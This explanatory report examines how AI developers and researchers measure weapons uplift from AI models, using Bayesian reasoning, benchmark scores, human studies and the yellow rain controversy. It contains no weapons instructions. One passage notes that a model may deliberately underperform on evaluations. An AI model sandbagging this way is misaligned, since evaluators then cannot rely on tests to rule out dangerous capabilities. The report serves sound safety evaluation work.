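# Interpreting Ambiguous Dual-Use Evidence of Weapons Uplift from AI Models

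## What is weapons uplift, and why is the evidence for it ambiguous?

Weapons uplift is how much more a person can do towards building or using a weapon with an AI model's help than without it. Researchers and governments use the term mainly for biological and chemical weapons and for serious cyberattacks. AI developers try to measure uplift before they release a model, because their safety policies require stronger safeguards for models that provide more of it. Most of the evidence they find fits both a harmless and a dangerous explanation.

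The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a typical result from September 2026. OpenAI gave the model 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question described a laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements, and the model earned credit only if it picked every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%. The 36 virologists recruited for comparison by SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, averaged 22.1%.

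One careful reader finds this alarming. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a main obstacle for an untrained attacker is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing). A model that more than doubles the specialists' score seems to make some of that skill available to anyone. The specialists also had a fair chance. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by a rival developer, says they answered questions in their own fields.

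Another equally careful reader could find this unconvincing because the test involved no laboratory work. Virologists who average 22% on these questions run successful experiments for a living, so the test probably measures something other than what makes laboratory work succeed. On a second OpenAI test, with open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its mark for a strong expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, also states that SecureBio's virology test does not directly assess laboratory execution or how much a model's help improves a user's results.

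Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and without it. The score measures only what the model does alone, so it can't be used to tell which of these readers is right.

### A difference between two conditions

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, beyond what public tools alone would allow. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper argues that a study has to fix in advance who the user is, what that user has without the model, which parts of an attack are in scope, how to score the results, and how large an effect counts. What the user has without the model is the comparison baseline, often the internet and sometimes an older model.

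Each of these choices can change the answer. The table uses made-up success rates for a single new model.

| User and task | Internet alone | Older model | New model | Gain over internet | Gain over older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, written test | 10% | 32% | 40% | 30 points (4 times) | 8 points (1.25 times) |
| Novice, laboratory task | 5% | 6% | 6% | 1 point (1.2 times) | none |
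| Specialist, laboratory task | 60% | 66% | 72% | 12 points (1.2 times) | 6 points (1.1 times) |

The first row could be reported as a fourfold gain. Compared with an older model that everyone already has, the gain on the same test shrinks to a quarter. In the laboratory, novices and specialists both improve by a factor of 1.2, but that means only one extra success per hundred attempts for novices and twelve for specialists, so a ratio can mislead without the underlying rates.

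Published results also depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

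Studies in this field often report a risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the first group succeeded at twice the rate of the second. In the laboratory trial, four of 77 people succeeded with models and five of 76 without, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For the laboratory trial it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. The interval from Zhang and colleagues, 2.63 to 6.87, lies wholly above 1, the value for no effect, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain they saw. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against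 directly comparing uplift estimates like these, because written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work measure different things.

Whether a result shows uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the task. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, a coding model, performed roughly on a par with human experts on two SecureBio tests, but no better than other openly available models. The release therefore added little or nothing on those tests to what anyone could already download, even though the comparison with experts makes it sound dangerous. A developer's baseline can also change over time. In its 2025 post, Anthropic argued for comparing a model with the most accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. In August 2026, it described uplift from its model Claude Fable 5 as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere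 else. Read literally, that is a much stricter test, since "anywhere else" includes other companies' models.

Uplift also depends on the user. Novice uplift is uplift to people without relevant training, and expert uplift is uplift to trained specialists, but people classed as novices can differ widely in background. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. Half of the participants in the laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues were from biological fields, though most had little practical experience. Users outside the laboratory vary even more. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting help and still has to do the physical work, while an organised group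 can pool skills and turn the same information into operations. A state programme gains less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) calls uplift "not well defined" until someone specifies the attacker. For a poorly equipped person working alone, the right measure might be whether they finish a task in a given time. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a product, it might be the yield of a harmless substitute.

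### Dual-use ability and the thresholds built on it

Even a well-designed comparison has a second source of ambiguity, because biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. As Anthropic acknowledged, the ability that lets Fable 5 help a researcher develop a treatment would also help someone develop a weapon. The two uses are often hard to tell apart. A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm may ask about a failed experiment in much the same words. In security, defenders use the same methods to find and repair software flaws that attackers use to find them. Strong performance is therefore expected from a dangerous model, but also from one that is simply good at science or programming. How far such a result should change a judgement depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each explanation.

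Developers have to act on such evidence, so they set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two in biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's two thresholds are similar. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that new weapons require. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

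A model can provide uplift without crossing a threshold, so a finding that it is below the threshold does not rule out uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic placed an earlier model, Mythos 5, below CB-2 but also stated that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

Evaluators rule a model out by showing that it is below a threshold and rule it in by showing that it is above. They can do neither for models in a wide zone around the threshold, and many of the best-known decisions concern models in that zone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology on a precautionary basis. The model scored above the marks OpenAI had set on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and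 the company accepts that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

Cyber capability is a clear example of a model moving from one category to the other. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. In September, it concluded in the Astra system card that the model met the Critical threshold. The August statement described the limits of the evidence, but readers easily mistake such statements for findings about the model, like the one in September.

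SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. That is a good reason for caution in deciding what to do, but it also encourages people to treat ambiguous evidence as though the most dangerous explanation were true. They can then mistake a precautionary assumption for a finding.

### Five kinds of evidence

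In a model-only test, evaluators observe how well a model answers set questions or completes set tasks without a human user. In a human study, they observe how people perform with a model and how similar people perform without it. In expert review, specialists examine what a model or its user produced and give their opinion of whether it would work. Records of real use show what people asked a deployed model to do and how it responded. Attack history shows what past attackers tried and how far they got.

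Only the human study includes both conditions that uplift compares. With the other four methods, someone has to argue for what the missing condition would have shown. SecureBio combined two of these methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four written knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists then questioned a version with its refusals removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records their judgement that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, although human input remained necessary. Their informed opinion about what the model added should carry some weight, but it is not a measured difference between two groups of experts.

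Human studies are scarce mainly because they are expensive. SecureBio estimates that developing a written or computer-based test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory study large enough to be informative costs millions. Developers release new models faster than anyone can repeat such a study.

Evidence from real events has the same gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incident reports and threat intelligence about cyberattacks rarely allow analysts to confidently attribute a trend to AI assistance, because it may have an unrelated cause. SecureBio expects the problem to persist even after an actual biological attack. It guesses that the first offenders to use AI would be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, and an investigator would have to show that the help was decisive.

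### Why nobody can run the decisive experiment

In principle, researchers could settle the matter for biology by asking two similar groups to make a real weapon, giving only one group the model, and counting the successes in each. No responsible institution would run this experiment, which would endanger the participants and everyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who carry out or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development also risk violating national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The results could be hazardous to share. Governments may hold relevant data, particularly on the use of AI by states, but much of it is classified.

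Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous task they care about. They might ask participants to grow low-risk bacteria or make a pharmaceutical. In some of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold, a model has to predict the results of harmless experiments, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

A proxy task has to be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong and hard enough to reveal a difference, and these requirements conflict. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience in biology, a harmless task with common bacteria. Four of the five people without a model passed the first day's work, as did all five with one, which left little room for the model to help at that stage. Anthropic had met the same difficulty in a 2024 pilot with eight participants. It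 saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. That result could be reassuring about the model, or it could be worrying because laboratory skill may be a weaker barrier than many experts had supposed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to establish which interpretation is right.

Cyber evaluators face fewer limits on what they can test. They can build an isolated copy of a program or a simulated network, let the model attack it, and see whether the attack works. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI ran on Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and a grader checks how far each attack gets on the actual software. Outside testers can also have a model look for new flaws in products that people use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in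 several release lines of a widely deployed database system, including the latest, and wrote a working attack.

So researchers can directly test whether an attack works in cyber, which they can almost never do in biology. But the test software is not a whole organisation with defenders watching it, and a successful attack by the model alone does not show how much more a particular person could do with the model than with tools already available.

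## How far should evidence that fits two explanations change a judgement?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a model that is either dangerous (above a capability threshold) or harmless (below it), the rule is:

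odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is harmless. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however alarming the result looks.

In an invented example, evaluators think before any testing that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. They give it a written biology test that dangerous models pass 95% of the time. Harmless models pass 80% of the time, because they are often good at biology too. If the new model passes, the likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19. The odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:9 to 1.19:9, or a probability of about 12%. If it fails, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, and the probability falls to about 3%.

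Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If all of them take the test, 95 of the dangerous models pass, but so do 720 of the harmless ones, so only 95 of the 815 models that pass, or about 12%, are dangerous. A model that passed is therefore probably harmless, even though 95% of dangerous models pass. It is easy to conclude the opposite by confusing the chance that a dangerous model passes with the chance that a model that passed is dangerous.

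The two readers of GPT-6 Astra's virology score in the previous section disagree about the number set at 80% in this example. The alarmed reader thinks a harmless model would rarely beat specialists at laboratory troubleshooting. The unconvinced reader thinks any model that is good at science would do so. Astra's score can't settle this, because they disagree about how other models would score.

A worst-case reading treats the 12% probability as if it were 100%. A developer may have good reasons to act that way, but the test adds little to them, since it raised the probability by only about two percentage points.

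### Tests that rule out and tests that rule in

The invented test is good for ruling out danger but poor for confirming it. Other combinations of pass rates give different results. Each case in the table starts from a 10% probability of danger, and all the figures are invented.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
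|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Very hard | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |
| Sharp | 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Useless | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A test result is strong evidence for one explanation only if it would be rare under the other. If a test is so hard that most dangerous models fail it, a failure is only weak evidence that a model is harmless, but a pass is strong evidence that it is dangerous, because harmless models would rarely pass.

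Most written biology tests are probably closer to the easy row. A clear failure is informative, because a model that doesn't know basic laboratory science could hardly guide a beginner through a difficult project, but a model that passes may still be no help to anyone planning harm. For a pass to be strong evidence, the task must be one that harmless models fail. In biology, the tasks most likely to meet that condition are the ones closest to making a weapon, which nobody can safely run.

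The useless row comes from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If an attack method succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, neither its success nor its failure is evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur therefore objects to the common practice of reporting only the success rate.

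A small test that finds no harmful output can also be weak evidence that a model is acceptable, if failures are rare. Suppose an unsafe model produces harmful output once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without any harmful output give a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a 10% probability that the model is unsafe to under 1%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result gives a ratio of 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 8%.

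Ruling out also assumes that a dangerous model would show its ability in the test. It may not, if the evaluators' elicitation is poor or if the model deliberately underperforms. Suppose weak elicitation lowers the pass rates on the easy test to 60% for dangerous models and 50% for harmless ones. A failure then reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 8%, compared with 3% on the original test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and calls current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". These doubts are a reason to check the 95% figure before relying on any failure, though poor performance after a determined effort to elicit the ability is still real evidence of safety.

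Nobody knows either pass rate precisely. Evaluators can estimate the rate for harmless models by running the test on models that people already use without apparent trouble. The report on Code World Model did something close to this when it found that other open models scored about as well. The rate for dangerous models is harder to estimate because there is no agreed set of them. Evaluators have to argue for a figure, and stating it openly at least lets others dispute it.

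### Why ten results may count as one

Evaluators rarely rely on one test. Under Bayes' rule, they can multiply the likelihood ratios from several results, but only if the results are independent both among dangerous models and among harmless ones. Within each group, passing one test must not change the chance of passing another.

Another invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose every model has either strong or weak general ability. A strong model passes any given biology test 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Strong models make up 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. A dangerous model therefore passes a given test 82% of the time and a harmless one 34% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

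If a model passes ten such tests, an evaluator who multiplies the ten ratios of 2.4 together gets more than 6,000, which turns a 10% suspicion into near certainty. The correct ratio is 3, which raises the probability to only 25%. The ten passes establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model is strong, but strong models are only three times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, so no number of further tests of this kind can push the ratio past 3. Each new result should count only for what it adds to the earlier results, because after the first few passes another pass is likely under either explanation.

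Real benchmarks seem to share causes in this way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often produced rankings as similar as those from benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

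Several studies have found that a single underlying factor accounts for most of the differences between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models and twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90%, but used only five benchmarks and 19 models. However, *One Capability or Many?* also cites an analysis of 44 benchmarks that found eight factors.

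These were mostly general benchmarks, not tests of weapons-related skill. Samples that mix small, weak models with large, strong ones also produce higher correlations than a comparison among leading models would. The figures therefore don't give the right discount for a set of biology tests, but they do make independence a poor default assumption. When SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on four written tests, all four results reflected the model's general ability, and the same organisation supplied all four tests. Together they are worth more than one result, but probably much less than four independent ones. A laboratory study with human participants would share fewer causes with these results and could add more, even if its result were less striking.

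### Heuer's competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts faced the same problem long before AI evaluators did, usually without numbers to put into Bayes' rule. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, proposed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the agency published in 1999. Analysts normally pick the explanation that looks most likely and collect evidence that fits it. Heuer wanted them to start with a full list of explanations and look for evidence that fits some but not others.

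The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method in which a group of people with different perspectives first lists the possible explanations, because individuals are poor at thinking of them all. The group then lists the evidence and draws up a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, the analysts ask how well it distinguishes between the explanations, a property Heuer called diagnosticity, which is a qualitative version of the likelihood ratio. They then try to eliminate explanations, and favour the one with the least evidence against it over the one with the most evidence for it.

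A simplified matrix for an AI model might look like this:

| Evidence | The model gives a novice real uplift | The model knows biology but adds little in practice | The test questions leaked into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a published test | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| High score on new, unpublished questions | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Novices do far better in the laboratory with the model than without it | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected |

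The high score on the published test fits the explanation in every column, so it doesn't help choose between them, though it may be the most quoted of the three results. The result on the unpublished questions makes a leak less plausible but doesn't show uplift, and only the laboratory result distinguishes uplift from knowledge alone.

It is doubtful that analysis of competing hypotheses improves people's judgement. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had recently trained in the method and to others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that among these 50 analysts, those using the method were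 less likely to take account of relevant base rates. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe a separate experiment by Whitesmith in which the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

Analysts understandably neglect base rates, because the matrix has no place for them. An explanation can fit the evidence in every row and still be very unlikely if it was very unlikely to begin with. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) points to another weakness, which is that working through the evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing that several items depend on each other. An evaluator who filled ten rows with ten correlated benchmarks would repeat the mistake from the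 previous example. The matrix is useful for finding rival explanations and the tests that would separate them, but the research gives little reason to trust it for the final probability.

### Yellow rain

A dispute from the 1980s shows what happens when investigators don't know how often their evidence turns up under the harmless explanation. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Samples contained abnormal levels of mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, which Haig described as "not indigenous to the region". The United States accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Official reports listed some 400 alleged attacks, based on refugees' accounts, spots of yellow material that refugees said had fallen from aircraft like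 rain, and laboratory findings of mycotoxins called trichothecenes.

*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the laboratory evidence at the time of Haig's speech was a single unconfirmed analysis of one leaf and stem sample. Army intelligence staff thought it unwise to publish the finding before anyone had repeated the analysis.

In January 1982 a British government scientist examined some of the yellow material, a suspected chemical weapon, under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then examined at least 100 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials replied that the attackers had added the pollen so that the poison would stay in victims' lungs. Nobody had predicted pollen in a chemical weapon, and an explanation gains no support from a finding that it was adjusted afterwards to fit.

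Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, suggested that the spots were bee faeces. Scientists could test this explanation, and Meselson and Robinson (2008) describe the results in *The Yellow Rain Affair*. The pollen came from local plants, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf. In one closely examined sample, the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 Seeley, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched hundreds of thousands of yellow spots fall over an acre or more from bees flying too high to be easily seen. Each of these observations is likely if the spots came from bees and very unlikely if they came from a Soviet factory.

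The bees explained the yellow spots but not the toxins. Chester Mirocha, whose University of Minnesota laboratory had reported most of the positive tests, made this point in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*, arguing that the leaves containing toxins did not have the spots. His argument didn't cover every positive sample, because the highest toxin level his laboratory reported was in a yellow sample that contained a lot of pollen. British and American government laboratories tested portions of the same sample and found no toxin. The US Army's laboratory found no toxin in any of 251 environmental samples.

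The value of the positive tests depended on the controls, which were samples from people who had not been near an alleged attack. The surviving accounts of those controls conflict. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer's 2007 reanalysis of declassified documents, reports toxins in 26 of 146 alleged victims and in none of the controls. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report that lists toxins in 24 of 146 controls. If both counts of positives are right, the rates were 18% among alleged victims and 16% among controls. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.1, so a positive test would be almost no evidence of an attack, whereas it could be strong evidence if the controls were all negative. Both sources give a total of 146, though the groups should be different, so one of them may have mislabelled the data.

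The natural background was also unknown when Haig spoke. Canadian investigators later tested the blood of 270 people in Thailand and found trichothecenes in five who had neither claimed exposure nor been near an alleged attack. British scientists found the toxins occurring naturally in Thai food crops. Comparing the 18% rate among alleged victims with the Canadian rate of about 2% would give a ratio of nearly 10, but the two rates come from different laboratories and methods. The likelihood ratio for the central physical evidence could therefore be close to 1 or close to 10, depending on which controls one accepts. Even the higher figure shows only that alleged victims tested positive more often, which contamination could also explain, because the Minnesota laboratory had previously handled the same toxins in much larger amounts. Experiments on monkeys later showed that a breakdown product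 of one of these toxins was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Most refugees gave samples weeks after the alleged attacks, so poisoning in an attack was also a poor explanation for the positive tests.

Interviewers had no proper comparison group either. In 1979, US Army interviewers had interpreters select refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, which excluded people from the same places who might have disagreed. When a joint Defense and State Department team began checking accounts in 1983, some witnesses withdrew their claims or said they had been repeating what others told them. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in about six months and found no medical confirmation of any.

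Katz and Singer conclude that chemical or toxin attacks did occur, although they can't identify the agent or who was responsible. They reviewed more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents and interviewed 48 experts on the case. They point out that bees can't account for reported illness and death, for alleged attacks with artillery or landmines, or for 69 reports from Afghanistan, where nobody has observed such bee flights. They found that more than 60% of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. They consider evidence from before 1983 more reliable because refugees later learned that claiming to be victims had advantages.

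Their objection to the bee theory as a complete explanation is fair. Disproving the claim that yellow spots were a weapon does not prove that nobody used any chemical weapon in three wars. But their positive case, like the original one, does not establish how often an invented or mistaken report would also match a battle or a flight, and the significance of a 60% match depends on that rate. In an active war zone, such matches could be frequent. One Hmong woman told the joint team that aircraft passed over her village every two or three days, and families from another village disagreed by up to four months about the date of a single incident.

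Katz and Singer scored 12 blocks of evidence in a matrix much like Heuer's, and attacks came out well ahead of natural causes and fabrication. Several of the blocks that favoured attacks, including the interviews and the details of each alleged attack, drew partly on the same refugee testimony, so they shouldn't count as separate support. Katz and Singer rated the toxin tests as fitting all three explanations equally well. They explained their judgements openly so that others could change them, and acknowledged that they could not draw certain conclusions from the laboratory results because controls and baseline data were missing.

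Neither side is neutral, since Meselson helped develop the bee explanation and Katz was a consultant to the State Department when the reanalysis appeared. On the published evidence, the original allegation that yellow rain was a toxin weapon is very probably wrong, and the broader claim that some chemical attacks occurred remains unproven. Better tests are unlikely to change that, because the investigation's blood, tissue and environmental samples no longer exist.

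## What do a model's own test scores show, high or low?

Unlike the yellow rain investigators, AI evaluators can easily repeat a test and give it to many models. A low score is usually stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, provided the model answered the questions, tried to get them right and had the tools to do so.

### How the main biology tests work

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the specialists' score. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that its designers wanted something other than an exam because exam-style questions measure knowledge of facts. But much laboratory work consists of interpreting an ambiguous result and deciding what to do next, using knowledge that people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. Many VCT questions therefore include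 images. The test covers methods with dual-use potential and leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

One wrong judgement about one statement on the test loses the whole question. Suppose a question has six statements. A virologist who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 92% of the time gets about 61%. Those totals are close to the real averages for virologists and for the best current models. Judgements about the statements in a real question are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain how people who score 22% can run successful experiments. It also shows that a score nearly three times as high may come from a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

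LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is broader and easier. Its multiple-choice questions cover DNA and protein sequences, laboratory protocols, research tools and scientific figures. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model must find an error inserted into a published protocol. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

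Multiple choice makes a test easier. Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, first without options and then with four cities to choose from. OpenAI removed that help by making ProtocolQA open-ended, and Astra scored below OpenAI's mark for a strong expert on that version.

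| Test | Format | Comparison with experts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Pick every true statement, often with an image | Virologists average about 22% in their own fields | Doing the work by hand |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find and explain an error in a published protocol | OpenAI's mark for a strong expert is 54% | Working out why a real experiment failed |
| LAB-Bench, other parts | Multiple choice | Leading models had largely caught up with or passed experts by mid-2025 | Knowledge specific to misuse, and all physical work |

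### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

When the VCT appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of any model, 43.8%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio also measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, two points more than OpenAI reported. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for that model, which OpenAI released on 17 November, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

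GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a newer version of the VCT that SecureBio built to be harder to pass by shortcuts, such as spotting patterns in how the questions are written. If shortcuts had produced much of the original score, the model should have scored lower on the newer version, so it probably does know the virology.

Other scores have stopped rising steadily. World-Class Biology is a SecureBio test of 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% on it in mid-2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a test of routine molecular biology, but slightly better on one about human pathogens. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability.

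OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology, the same rating as its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that results fell slightly on the tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold and improved slightly overall on the tests for its Critical threshold.

OpenAI has also begun trying out tests that use harmless work to measure abilities the older ones miss. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reproduces its descriptions of three of them:

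- Bio-Probe asks the model how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent and build new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.
- A simulation by Sequitur Research asks it to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms, recovering from mistakes without further instructions.

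Bio-Probe uses unpublished results to guard against memorised answers, but it has only 21 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so only a very high or very low score would be informative. The simulation comes closer to laboratory work than any written test, but it assumes a well-equipped facility, which a lone attacker would lack. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

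In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests use images and charts chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what a scientist sees on a normal day. That is a fair criticism of the older scores, including those that made models look better than specialists.

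Some computer tasks can be tested directly, without a proxy. In ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper describing it. With its refusals removed, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. This is direct evidence that the model can do this kind of computational work, but it doesn't measure uplift.

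### The dispute over high scores

A SecureBio post defends such tests by placing them in a hierarchy of evidence. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, because they are easy to make but won't convince a sceptic. Tests of models come next, then laboratory studies with human participants, and finally actual attacks or near-misses involving AI. The post compares model tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which come between a theory of how a drug works and a trial in patients. Cell experiments alone aren't enough to approve a drug, but they are useful because nobody would run a full trial on every candidate molecule.

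The main argument for testing models is that running an existing test on a new model costs a fraction of what the test cost to develop, and the results are comparable across models and over time. A well-run laboratory study is more convincing, but researchers might manage only one a year. SecureBio complains that people who dismiss tests altogether are demanding evidence that researchers can't produce fast enough to keep up with the field.

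SecureBio's critics mostly accept this but object to what people conclude from the scores. Ho and Berg examined the published biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. They found that poor performance was good evidence that a model added little risk, but that good performance was highly ambiguous. They also found that the tests barely covered two obstacles, physical skill that people learn only by doing and access to a suitable laboratory. They considered neither obstacle decisive, since they thought sceptics might be exaggerating the importance of physical skill and many people already have access to laboratories.

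Ho and Berg also found it hard to tell what many of the evaluations measured. Anthropic, which published more than any other company, had described one threshold as a fivefold improvement on an internet-only score of 25%. That would be 125%, but Anthropic had not explained whether its scale went above 100%. Ho and Berg could find no published biological evaluations from four of the eight companies, and they suspected that the need to keep dangerous information private explained only part of this secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) likewise found that developers' reports were weak on examples of test questions.

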